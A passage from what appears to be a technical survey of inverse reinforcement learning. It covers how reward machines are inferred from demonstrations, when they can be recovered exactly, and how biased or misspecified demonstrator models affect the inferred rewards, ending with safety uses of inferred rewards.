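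Other researchers have dropped some of these assumptions, mostly for agents that observe rewards. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, need neither labels nor a fixed number of nodes. They look for cases where the same step earned different rewards, and use integer programming to find a machine that explains the differences. They start with two nodes and add another whenever no solution exists. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, infer machines up to a thousand times faster than earlier methods, including Hyde and Santos's, but their method requires labels as well as rewards.

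In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) train a neural network to turn images or coordinates into labels while learning the reward machine. Both parts learn by predicting the observed rewards. Performance was about the same with 5 or 30 nodes, so the number of nodes may matter little for this method. But they set the number of labels to its true value, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

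**Noisy labels.** Labels that come from sensors can often be wrong even when the sensors are good. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time in a grid where 2 of the 108 cells have coffee machines. When the sensor signals coffee, the probability that the cell has a machine is only 65%, because the many cells without a machine produce false alarms.

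Their method draws ten possible label sequences from each noisy recording and looks for a machine that balances simplicity against the number of sequences it gets wrong. The agent then keeps a probability for each node of the machine instead of assuming that it knows the current one. On the coffee task, with labels that were only 80% reliable, it did about as well as an agent with a handwritten machine, and a method that treated the labels as correct did much worse. At the same reliability, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. If each of five detections is right 80% of the time, all five are right in only about a third of runs.

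Parac and colleagues also rely on observed outcomes. Their learner is told, without error, whether each run succeeded, failed or was unfinished, and the rewards for these outcomes are fixed at 1, −1 and 0. A learner that receives only behaviour lacks this information. In Topper and colleagues' method, one missed coffee label would leave the demonstrator in the "no coffee" state, so its walk to the office would look like a mistake.

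In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) learn both the labels and the machine's structure from video demonstrations, without observing rewards. They convert each frame into a list of features and group similar frames. Each group becomes a subgoal, assuming that demonstrations pass through subgoals more often than other states. The machine's transitions follow the orders in which the subgoals appeared. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, the method needed one demonstration for stacking three blocks in a fixed order, and six for placing three blocks at set locations, to cover the possible variations.

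However, Baert and colleagues set the reward values themselves rather than infer them. They assign 1 to the final goal and use potential shaping to reward progress towards it. Their machine records what the demonstrator did and in what order, so it can't show that one outcome is worth twice as much as another, unlike Topper and colleagues' machine, which did so for strong and weak coffee. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) also do without observed rewards and given labels, and they work out what trajectory data a learner would need.

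## When a reward machine can be recovered exactly

Topper and colleagues' search returned the true reward machine in only one of three gridworlds. More data or a longer search might have corrected the other two, but some machines fit a demonstrator's behaviour equally well no matter how much of it the learner sees. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) study the best case, in which the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. They prove what the learner can recover and how much history it needs.

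The learner is also given the transition dynamics, the discount factor, every state's label and an upper limit on the number of nodes in the reward machine. It observes neither the rewards nor the machine's current node. The demonstrator is entropy-regularised, so each machine has exactly one optimal policy, which gives every action a positive probability. That policy, π(a|s,u), depends only on the environment's state s and the node u.

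### Comparing behaviour after different histories

The learner can't see the node, but it can see the labels that led there. Shehab and colleagues therefore rewrite the policy in terms of label histories:

π(a|s,σ) = π(a|s,u), where u is the node that the machine reaches after the labels σ

The prefix tree policy gives the action probabilities for every state and every label history that can lead to that state. The history includes the current state's label. The policy gets its name because the possible histories form a tree that branches with each new label.

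Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if they produce the same prefix tree policy there. No amount of behaviour in that environment can distinguish them, so "exact" recovery means finding a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

Suppose the robot in the corridor repeats the coffee errand forever. Each delivery earns a reward of 1 and returns the machine to "no coffee". In the middle cell, the demonstrator usually moves right when the history is "empty" and left when it is "empty, coffee, empty". If both histories led to the same node, the action probabilities would be the same, so the histories must lead to different nodes.

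If π(a|s,σ) and π(a|s,σ′) differ for at least one state and action, σ and σ′ lead to different nodes. If the policies match, we can't conclude that σ and σ′ lead to the same node. For example, the demonstrator behaves the same way after "empty, office, empty" as after "empty", but the two sequences could still lead to separate nodes that produce the same behaviour.

### Finding the smallest machine

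Shehab and colleagues collect every pair of histories that must lead to different nodes and turn the pairs into constraints for a satisfiability solver. This is a program that looks for true-or-false values that meet a set of logical conditions. Here, each variable is true if a particular label takes the machine from node i to node j. The solver has to meet two main conditions:

- From each node, each label leads to exactly one node.
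- For each pair of histories, following the two sets of labels from the starting node leads to different nodes.

The search starts with one node and adds more only if necessary, as in Xu and colleagues' method. A single pair rules out a one-node machine, since every history in such a machine ends at the same node. Two nodes are enough for the repeating errand.

Many tasks depend on the order of events but not on how long each one lasts. For these tasks, Shehab and colleagues add a condition called non-stuttering, which requires that a label that takes the machine into a node also keeps it there. The learner can then shorten a history such as AAABC to ABC, which removes many redundant pairs.

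The solver finds the machine's transitions but not its rewards. Once the transitions are fixed, the product process is an ordinary Markov decision process with a known policy, so ordinary IRL can fill in the reward table ρ. Cao and colleagues' formula gives one equation for each state, node and action:

E[ρ(u,L(s′))] = λ log π(a|s,u) + V(s,u) − γE[V(s′,u′)]

The unknowns are the table's entries and the values V, and the equations are linear in both. The reward can depend only on the node and the label, so it has much less freedom than a separate reward for every state and action. Shehab and colleagues solve this step with a linear-algebra method from their earlier work.

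### How much history is enough

A demonstrator could behave the same way for a thousand steps and then reveal a difference. Shehab and colleagues prove that the learner can nevertheless stop at a finite length. If the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most u nodes, histories of up to

|S|u²

labels are enough. Any machine that satisfies all the constraints from these histories also satisfies the constraints from longer ones.

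The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a candidate machine satisfies every constraint up to this length but violates one for a longer pair of histories, σ and σ′. The machine then sends both histories to the same node, although the demonstrator acts differently after them in some state s.

If the true machine and the candidate run side by side, each step has a current state, a node in the true machine and a node in the candidate, so there are at most |S|u² combinations. A history longer than |S|u² must pass through some combination twice. Cutting out everything between the two visits leaves a shorter history that is still possible in the environment and ends in the same state and the same two nodes.

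Repeating the cut brings both σ and σ′ within the limit. The demonstrator still acts differently after the two shortened histories, because its policy depends only on the state and the true node. But the candidate sends both histories to the same node, so it breaks a constraint within the limit, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Shehab and colleagues' main example is a patrol task on a 4-by-4 grid with four rooms. The robot must visit rooms A, B, C and D in that order, and gets a reward of 1 each time it completes the round. The true machine has four nodes, so the theorem requires histories of up to 16 × 4² = 256 labels. There are more than 10⁷⁵ possible label histories of that length, too many for any computer to examine.

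In practice, histories of up to six labels were enough. Four nodes and four labels allow about 4.3 billion sets of transitions, and the solver found only six that fit. All six are the true machine and differ only in how the three nodes other than the starting one are named.

| Task | States | Length guaranteed by the theorem | Length used | Pairs of histories | Solver time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
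| Patrol | 16 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 |
| Patrol, without the non-stuttering condition | 16 | 256 | 6 | 168,341 | 6.97 |
| Patrol with a hallway between rooms | 9 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 |
| Stacking blocks in order | 60 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 |
| Stacking with a forbidden configuration | 60 | 960 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.48 |

The non-stuttering condition cut the number of constraints by a factor of 23. It saved time mostly in writing the constraints rather than solving them. The hallway required longer histories because the robot has to cross it between rooms. The shortest history that reaches the last node is ABC without the hallway and AHBHC with it.

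A learner that uses short histories can check whether they were long enough by listing every reward machine that fits, up to some maximum number of nodes. If all of these machines are policy-equivalent, longer histories can't change the answer, provided the true machine has no more than that number of nodes.

Running two machines side by side also gives a quick test of policy-equivalence. The learner visits every reachable combination of a state and one node from each machine, and compares the action probabilities. Two patrol machines have at most 256 such combinations. Murjani and Patel use a similar construction to decide whether a fixed policy could ever distinguish two models of an environment's dynamics. In under five seconds, their algorithm checked about a million combinations and confirmed that two models were indistinguishable. When it finds a difference, it returns the shortest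 experiment that would reveal it.

### A task with a forbidden configuration

Three coloured blocks can be arranged in three piles in 60 ways, and a robot can move the top block of any pile. In the simpler task, the robot earns a reward for building configurations a, b and c in order. The method recovered the true machine for this task up to renaming. In the harder task, the robot must build a and then b without passing through a forbidden configuration, d. It earns 1 at every step from the moment it succeeds, but if it passes through d, it earns 0.2 immediately and nothing afterwards.

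The true machine has four nodes, which stand for "nothing built", "a built", "success" and "failure". After a success or a failure, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so an entropy-regularised demonstrator moves at random. Because its behaviour is the same at both nodes, the solver can send a successful history to either one, and later labels can move the machine back and forth between them. With four nodes, more than 1,000 sets of transitions fit this behaviour.

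With three nodes, only one set fits, apart from renaming. It merges success and failure into a single final node.

The merged machine can still represent a preference for b over d, because its reward table has a separate entry for each step into the final node. If γ = 0.9 and the reward of 1 begins on the step that completes b, then in the true machine completing b is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while entering d is worth 0.2. The merged machine produces the same behaviour if it gives 10 once for b, 0.2 once for d, and 0 at every later step.

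Behaviour determines the difference of 9.8 between the rewards for the two steps, but not the rewards themselves. Another table that fits the same behaviour gives 4.8 for b, −5 for d and about 0.58 for every later step. Configuration d has a penalty in this table but a small positive reward in the true one.

These differences don't affect behaviour in the original environment, but they could matter if someone added a switch that ends the run. Under the true rewards, an agent that has succeeded should avoid the switch because using it would lose the agent 1 for every remaining step, whereas it would lose nothing under the table that gives 10 and 0.2.

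### Memory that behaviour cannot reveal

Potential shaping applies to a machine's nodes as well as to the environment's states. If each node u has a potential Φ(u), the shaped reward table is

ρ′(u,ℓ) = ρ(u,ℓ) + γΦ(δ(u,ℓ)) − Φ(u)

The new rewards still depend only on the node and the label, so the result is another reward machine. As with ordinary shaping, the change doesn't affect behaviour when runs never end. *Reward Machines* (2020) uses this kind of shaping to speed up training. It calculates a value for each node as if the agent could choose the labels directly, then uses these values to set potentials that encourage progress through the machine.

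Node potentials are another source of ambiguity for an IRL learner. The patrol machine's table has 16 rewards, and at least four numbers in it remain undetermined, one for each node.

Shaping can even add memory to a reward that had none. Suppose runs never end, and a demonstrator in the corridor gets a reward of 1 whenever a move leaves it in the coffee machine's cell. This reward is Markovian, and a one-node machine can represent it. Now take a two-node machine that tracks which end of the corridor the robot visited last, starting at "office". Give "office" a potential of 0 and "coffee machine" a potential of 1. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are:

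| End visited last | Coffee | Office | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee machine | 0.9 | −1 | −0.1 |

Moving from the middle cell into the office now gives a reward of 0 if the robot last visited the office and −1 if it last visited the coffee machine. The state, action and next state are the same in both cases, so the reward is non-Markovian. But the demonstrator behaves as before. If it moves right, left, left, for example, its return is 1.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.81 × 1 = 1, the same as under the original reward.

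Behaviour can therefore show that a reward depends on history, as it does for the coffee errand, but it can't show that a reward doesn't. If an entropy-regularised demonstrator has the same action probabilities in a state regardless of history, its reward could be Markovian or a shaped version of a Markovian reward whose machine has any number of nodes. Shehab and colleagues' method would return a one-node machine because it searches for the smallest machine, not because the demonstrations rule out larger ones.

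The preference is usually harmless, because a reward and its shaped version have the same optimal policies even when the transition dynamics change. This holds if runs never end and the labels and discount factor stay the same.

Choosing the smallest machine may not single one out, because different machines can tie for smallest. For the repeating coffee errand, one two-node machine tracks whether the robot has coffee. Another moves to node 2 on "coffee" and to node 1 on "office", and switches nodes on "empty". This second machine produces the same behaviour if it gives a reward of 0.9 for stepping away from the coffee machine, −1 for carrying coffee back to it, and 0 otherwise. The non-stuttering condition excludes it, because one "empty" moves it into a node and the next "empty" moves it out again.

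### Learning from a limited number of demonstrations

Real demonstrations provide counts of actions instead of exact probabilities, and two sets of counts nearly always differ a little. If the learner treated every difference as real, it would separate histories that lead to the same node. Shehab and colleagues therefore use a statistical test to decide which pairs of histories have counts that differ by more than chance would explain. Some of these decisions will be wrong, so they also use a solver that can leave some constraints unsatisfied.

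Small differences in behavior take a lot of data to detect. To distinguish a 50% chance of choosing an action after one history from a 51% chance after another, at the usual 5% significance level, the learner needs roughly 20,000 visits to the state after each history. Sparse rewards make such differences common, as in the cells far from the coffee machine in the hundred-cell corridor.

Shehab and colleagues simulated demonstrations of 20 steps each for both stacking tasks and counted the sets of transitions that fitted:

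| Demonstrations | Stacking in order | Stacking with a forbidden configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

These counts include renamings, so a count of 2 corresponds to a single machine. In the simpler task, 5,000 demonstrations narrowed the choice to two machines. The wrong one goes back a stage if the robot returns to configuration a after building b. It still fitted the data with 100,000 demonstrations, but not with a million.

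In the harder task, even a million demonstrations left two possible machines. One of them wrongly stays at "a built" if the robot passes through the forbidden configuration after building a. To rule it out, the learner would need demonstrations showing how the demonstrator behaves when it returns to a after passing through the forbidden configuration. But the demonstrator moves at random from then on, so it rarely returns to a within the 20 steps. Topper and colleagues' learner missed the rule against recharging while wet for a similar reason.

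The stacking demonstrator would eventually return to a by chance, but other demonstrators may never do what the learner needs to see. Murjani and Patel give the example of a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery. The planner's records, however long, can't show whether delays persist into the next period. A single shipment sent on that route just after a late one would provide evidence.

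Shehab and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated two-joint robot arm that had to reach three poses. They divided the arm's positions and speeds into about 17.4 million states. Even for a three-node machine, the theorem would require histories of up to 157 million labels, but each run lasted 160 steps. The theorem therefore gives no practical guidance on how much data such a robot needs.

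Their last test used the 200 trajectories of thirsty mice that Ashwood and colleagues had selected. The method found a single machine with at most two nodes, in which a mouse first heads for the water port and then explores or goes home. This agrees with the switching models, but the inferred rewards fitted the mice's behavior poorly. The policy they produced was 2.66 away from the mice's estimated policy, compared with 2.97 for a uniformly random policy and 0 for a perfect match.

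The assumption of an entropy-regularised demonstrator is part of the problem, because such a demonstrator gives every action a nonzero probability. About 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero, because the mice never visited most states or never tried many of the actions. The reward formula takes the logarithm of these probabilities, which is undefined at zero, so Shehab and colleagues had to raise every probability to at least 0.05 before fitting the rewards. They also note that rewards based only on nodes and labels may be unable to reproduce an arbitrary policy.

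### Learning the labels as well

A person still has to supply the labels, which requires some idea of what matters in the task. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), Shehab and colleagues infer the labels and the machine's transitions together. They give the solver extra variables that assign a label to each state, and the constraints compare state histories instead of label histories. The same limit of |S|u² applies. The method doesn't require the number of labels in advance, since there can't be more useful labels than states.

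The method was tested in a 4-by-4 warehouse where a robot repeatedly travels from a pickup cell to a drop-off cell while avoiding four dangerous cells. With histories of up to nine states, it sorted the cells into four groups (pickup, drop-off, dangerous and all others) and recovered the true machine up to renaming. Each inferred label only marks a group of cells that affect the machine in the same way, so a person would still have to work out which group means "danger".

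Comparing whole sequences of states takes a lot of computation. On the patrol grid, histories of up to nine states produced 414 million pairs that must lead to different nodes, so Shehab and colleagues gave the solver a random sample of them. They also developed an active version that chooses which histories to examine.

The active version first solves the problem with short histories, which leaves many candidate reward machines. It then looks for two longer histories that end in the same cell and split the candidates as evenly as possible between those that send both histories to one node and those that send them to different nodes. If the demonstrator's action probabilities differ after the two histories, the learner discards the candidates that send both to one node. If the probabilities are the same, it can't discard any, because different nodes can produce the same behaviour.

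| Patrol with unknown labels | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | 9 | 13 |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Pairs that must lead to different nodes | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Total time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

The initial stage took about two thirds of the active version's time. It used every history of up to six states and left 1,152 candidates. When the active version used a sample of 200 candidates to choose the histories, it reached the true machine and labels by length 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials, compared with 83.3% for a sample of 100. Choosing pairs of histories at random left an average of 378 candidates, compared with the 36 renamings of the true solution.

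For the warehouse task, Shehab and colleagues kept 10,000 of more than 150,000 candidates. With a sample of 100, all 15 trials reached the true solution by length 12, while random choice had produced no useful constraints by length 20.

Each query in these experiments returned the demonstrator's exact action probabilities after a chosen history. Estimating them from a real demonstrator would require recreating the same sequence of states many times, even though the robot sometimes slips. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation rather than a complete practical method, and leave limited data and larger robotic tasks for later.

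They also suggest stopping once all remaining candidates are policy-equivalent, instead of waiting until the candidates differ only in the names of their nodes and labels. A learner that allowed four nodes in the forbidden-configuration task would need this looser rule, because no history can distinguish the success node from the failure node.

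## Other explanations for history-dependent behaviour

Methods that infer reward machines from behaviour assume that a demonstrator who acts differently after different histories does so because of the reward. But people also remember things unrelated to what they want, and those memories can affect how they act.

Suppose a commuter takes a train to an interchange, then goes home by bus or on foot. The train usually takes 30 minutes, but on 30% of days it runs late and takes 40. The walk always takes 20 minutes. The bus takes 10 minutes on 75% of days and 40 minutes on the other 25%, when the roads are congested. She takes the bus if the train was on time and walks if it was late. An observer who records her state only as "at the interchange" sees her make different choices in the same state, and at least five explanations fit this behaviour.

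Her reward may depend on the delay. After a late train she has no time to cook, so buying dinner at a shop on the walking route is worth 15 minutes to her, while on other days it is worth nothing. This reward is non-Markovian, and a two-node reward machine can represent it.

Alternatively, she may have a Markovian reward of −1 per minute and treat the delay as evidence about the roads. If she believes that trains run late on 60% of congested days and 20% of other days, a late train raises the probability of congestion from 25% to 50%. She then expects the bus to take 25 minutes, which is longer than the walk. After an on-time train, the probability falls to about 14%, and she expects the bus to take about 14 minutes.

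Alternatively, the delay may give her no information about the roads but leave her less time to spare. Suppose each minute of the journey beyond the 70th bothers her three times as much as an earlier one. After an on-time train, even the slow bus gets her home in 70 minutes, so she takes the bus because it averages 17.5 minutes and walking takes 20. After a late train, the slow bus would bring the total to 80 minutes, which she counts as 100. The whole journey then counts as 62.5 minutes on average by bus and 60 on foot, so she walks.

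She may also change her goal, like the demonstrators in switching-reward models. She sets out wanting only to get home, but the delay makes her give up on an early evening and decide to buy dinner instead. Or she may walk out of habit, because she once found the bus stop closed after a late train and has walked after late trains ever since.

On ordinary days, all five commuters make the same choices. The method of Shehab and colleagues would infer at least two nodes in every case. An observer could separate the explanations by changing her circumstances:

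| Explanation | After a late train, a live map shows clear roads | The delay has a known cause unrelated to traffic | The shop is closed | She hears about the delay before leaving work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward depends on the delay | Walks | Walks | Takes the bus | Packs a shopping bag |
| Belief about the roads | Takes the bus | Takes the bus | Walks | No bag |
| Dislike of very long journeys | Takes the bus | Walks | Walks | No bag |
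| Change of goal | Walks | Walks | Takes the bus | No bag |
| Habit | Walks | Walks | Walks | No bag |

The live map separates the belief and the dislike of long journeys from the other three explanations, and a known cause for the delay separates the belief from the dislike. Closing the shop separates the habit from the two explanations that involve dinner, which are a reward that depends on the delay and a change of goal. Only the bag separates those two, because a commuter whose reward depends on the delay can plan for dinner before the delay happens.

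The tests only work for explanations the observer has thought of. A commuter who wrongly believes that bad luck comes in runs would match the "long journeys" row in every column. To tell the two explanations apart, the observer could put her on a faster train that is due to take 20 minutes but takes 30. This train is late but leaves her as much time as an ordinary on-time train, so only the superstitious commuter would walk.

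The observer may also not see part of the state. The unseen factors that Rawat and Rust use to explain apparent noise can also explain apparent memory. If the commuter can see the roads from the train window, she doesn't need to remember the delay, but late trains and walks will still tend to occur together.

### Attitudes to risk

The commuter who dislikes very long journeys has a Markovian reward for each step, −1 per minute, but she cares about the total in a way that isn't proportional. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study demonstrators of this kind. In their example, someone who has earned nothing so far might prefer a certain €50 to a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. The same person might take the gamble with €1,000 already in their wallet. Their model of the demonstrator maximises

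E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where H is the number of steps and U is an increasing function called the utility. A straight-line U gives ordinary reward maximisation. A concave U makes the demonstrator avoid risk, and a convex one makes it seek risk.

Such a demonstrator needs to remember only the reward collected so far, y. With states (s,y), the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process that gives a reward of U(y) at the end of the run and 0 before. A demonstrator with dense, Markovian step rewards can therefore act exactly like one with a sparse, history-dependent reward. When outcomes are certain, U has no effect because every increasing U ranks the totals in the same order, which is why the commuter goes back to the bus when given the live map.

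An IRL learner can't simply add y, the total reward so far, to the state, because each candidate reward would give a different y for the same history. It would have to store the whole history instead. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by assuming that the learner knows the reward and infers only the utility function U. The number of possible values of y can still grow exponentially with the number of steps, so they round the rewards to a grid.

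One of their algorithms starts with a guess at U and computes the best policy for it. It then lowers U at totals that this policy reaches more often than the demonstrator does, raises U at totals the policy reaches less often, and repeats with the new U.

Many utility functions can fit the same demonstrations, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that two such functions may share no optimal policy once the transition dynamics or the rewards change. Demonstrations from more environments solve this in principle. With at least three states, two actions and two steps, the optimal policies for every possible combination of dynamics and rewards determine the utility function U exactly, but no real learner could observe them all.

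They also asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step task with monetary rewards, for different states, steps and amounts already earned. Ten people's answers depended on the amount earned. The participants had full information about the task, so beliefs about hidden states are unlikely to explain this. But the sample was small, the choices were hypothetical, and a question that mentions past earnings may prompt people to consider them.

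Risk also matters for a learner that only imitates. For any demonstrator, there is a policy based only on the current state and the step number that takes each action in each state at each step as often as the demonstrator does, and so earns the same average reward. The spread of total rewards can still be quite different. Suppose an imitator of the commuter ignores the delay and walks on a random 30% of days. Its average journey is 51.25 minutes, the same as hers if delays and congestion are unrelated, but it has an 80-minute journey on about 5% of days, while she never has one.

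Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, therefore try to match the whole distribution of total rewards. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In one three-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, every policy without memory produces a distribution at least 0.5 away from the demonstrator's.

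A policy that also tracks the accumulated reward can match the distribution exactly, even if the demonstrator's own memory works differently. For each state and accumulated reward, it takes each action as often as the demonstrator did on average. If the learner rounds rewards to multiples of θ, the error over H steps is at most Hθ, or 0.1 for ten steps and θ = 0.01. The learner also needs to know the reward. Otherwise, it has to match the distribution for every possible reward, which is much harder.

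### A reward or a way of planning?

The tests for the commuter assume that she chooses sensibly, apart from her habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner knows the person's policy π exactly and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

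Every reward belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Three pairs are especially simple:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always follows π | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other |

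A pair with the opposite reward also produces π. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. In the commuter's case, this pair describes someone who wants the longest possible journey and is very bad at getting it. She would make the same choices as the commuter described by (p, R) in every test in the table and in any other environment.

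Preferring simple explanations does little to rule out the three pairs in the table, because none of them can be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces any fitting pair can apply the planner to the reward to get π, and a few more lines turn π into any of the three pairs. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few more lines.

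They argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than these, because it has to specify a person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced their willingness to pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to account for that difference.

This last step is a conjecture, and part of the argument depends on it. Simplicity priors usually halve a program's probability for each extra bit, so an extra 20 bits make an explanation about a million times less probable. If the reasonable pair were the simplest, even a short wrapper could make the three pairs in the table very improbable. Simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer a reward over its opposite, because a program that maximises a reward is about as long as one that minimises its negative.

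Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar problems remain if the measure includes running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out the three pairs, but other pairs can meet that requirement.

They don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. A learner could use a few such assumptions and infer the rest from data.

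It could also look at how the demonstrator makes decisions. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker, either to win money or to flatter Bob by losing to him. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls when it is low, she wants to lose. Both procedures can lead to the same call through different internal steps. Interpreting those steps still requires knowing what the variables in the program, or the signals in Alice's brain, stand for.

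### Which wrong assumptions do little harm

A learner can recover the best policy under a fairly weak assumption about the planner. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider a learner that assumes the noisy-rational model with values Q*, when the demonstrator may follow some other rule. They prove that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and the actions it takes most often in each state are exactly the optimal ones.

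The model assigns higher value to more frequent actions, so the most frequent ones become optimal under the inferred reward. For example, a demonstrator might pick the best action 60% of the time whether the stakes are large or small. The learner would estimate the stakes incorrectly but still find the best policy. The assumption that the best action is the most frequent one excludes the commuter who wants a long journey, because she usually takes the worst action for her goal.

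The conditions are stricter if the reward must also rank all other policies correctly. The noisy-rational model then tolerates no error except a wrong value of β, which only rescales the reward. The same holds for the corrected model that allows for future mistakes. The model of a perfectly optimal demonstrator tolerates no errors.

Errors about discounting are much more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that for all three models, even the smallest error in γ can lead to a very wrong reward. They use a distance between rewards that is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and never exceeds 1. No error in γ is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

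Potential shaping explains why. Suppose runs in the corridor never end, the learner assumes γ = 0.9, and a reward of 1 for each arrival at the office fits the demonstrations. Giving the office a potential of 200 fits equally well. This adds 180 for entering the office and subtracts 200 for leaving one step later. At γ = 0.9, the later 200 is discounted to 180, so the two cancel. If the true discount factor is 0.91, the 200 is discounted to only 182, and the shaping lowers the value of each visit by 2. That is more than the reward of 1, so an agent that plans with the true factor would avoid the office.

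Successor redistribution causes problems when the transition dynamics are slightly wrong. On the slippery floor, where the robot slips 20% of the time, adding 100 for reaching the coffee machine and subtracting 400 for slipping leaves the average reward unchanged. If the robot actually slips 21% of the time, the same change lowers the average reward by 5.

These are worst cases. A learner that prefers small rewards wouldn't normally choose a potential of 200, but it could still go wrong if the demonstrator's true reward contained terms like these. Mistakes are also likely in the discount factor. Researchers often choose γ fairly arbitrarily, and the three standard models all keep it constant, whereas behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones.

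A related theorem shows that small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. The proof uses demonstrators whose rewards are close to zero, so they act almost at random, like those in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state example. Skalse and Abate note that such rewards are unlikely in practice and suggest excluding them.

### Learning from biased demonstrators

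*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates specific biases to measure their effect on reward inference. Each bias changes one part of the Bellman equation. An optimistic demonstrator overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a myopic one looks only a few steps ahead. Others exaggerate their control over random events, discount hyperbolically, or care about the highest reward in a run instead of the total.

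The first experiments used 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. When the learner knew the exact bias, almost every type of bias had at least one setting where the demonstrator's behaviour revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was a bias in how the demonstrator perceives gains and losses. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result doesn't mean that biases help in general.

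Biases can help with inferring the reward because a rational demonstrator may do the same thing under many different rewards. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic under four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

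| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

Guessing among four rewards would also give 25%, so the more far-sighted drivers revealed almost nothing.

This advantage depends on using the right model. When Chan and colleagues assumed that biased demonstrators were noisy-rational, the learner could form a worse estimate than if it had ignored the demonstrations. In one grid, a myopic demonstrator went to a small nearby reward because it couldn't see far enough to notice a larger one. The learner, assuming the demonstrator was noisy-rational, treated this choice as evidence that the larger reward wasn't worth much more.

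An approximate model was often enough to avoid this. The learner usually did better than with the noisy-rational model when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it treated a demonstrator with a short planning horizon as one with a low discount factor. These results seem to conflict with the theorems on discounting because the theorems allow any reward, including those with the large potentials that cause the harm. In the random environments, the learner chose among only 64 rewards, each giving one of four values for leaving each of three states, so there was little scope for such potentials.

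The simulations don't show how to find out which biases a real person has. Earlier work by Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data, starting from a noisy-rational one, but the gains were limited. Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act myopically when they demonstrate a task, but they haven't tested this with real people.

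## Acting on an inferred reward when safety is at stake

An inferred reward can be good enough for one purpose and dangerous for another, because different uses depend on different parts of it:

| Use | What the inferred reward has to get right |
|---|---|
| Training an agent in the same environment | The ranking of policies there |
| Training an agent elsewhere | The ranking of policies under the new dynamics |
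| Setting constraints | Which states and sequences are unacceptable, including those the demonstrator avoided |
| Judging what another system is pursuing | How the system would act in situations that nobody has observed |

The safest use of an inferred reward is to train an agent in the original environment. Skalse and Abate prove that if the demonstrator is noisy-rational, every reward that fits unlimited demonstrations ranks all policies in that environment in the same order as the true reward. If the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, the rewards that fit have the same best policies as the true reward but may rank the other policies differently. Suppose such a demonstrator avoids both scratching a wall, which has a penalty of 1, and hitting a person, which has a penalty of 1,000. A reward with the two penalties swapped can fit just as well, so an agent whose training stops early might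 have learned to avoid scratching the wall but not hitting the person.

### When the environment changes

The same demonstrations may provide almost no information about rewards in a different environment. Skalse and colleagues consider every state-action pair whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments. They prove that, for any expected rewards chosen for these pairs in the new environment, some reward function produces exactly those values and still fits the old environment perfectly.

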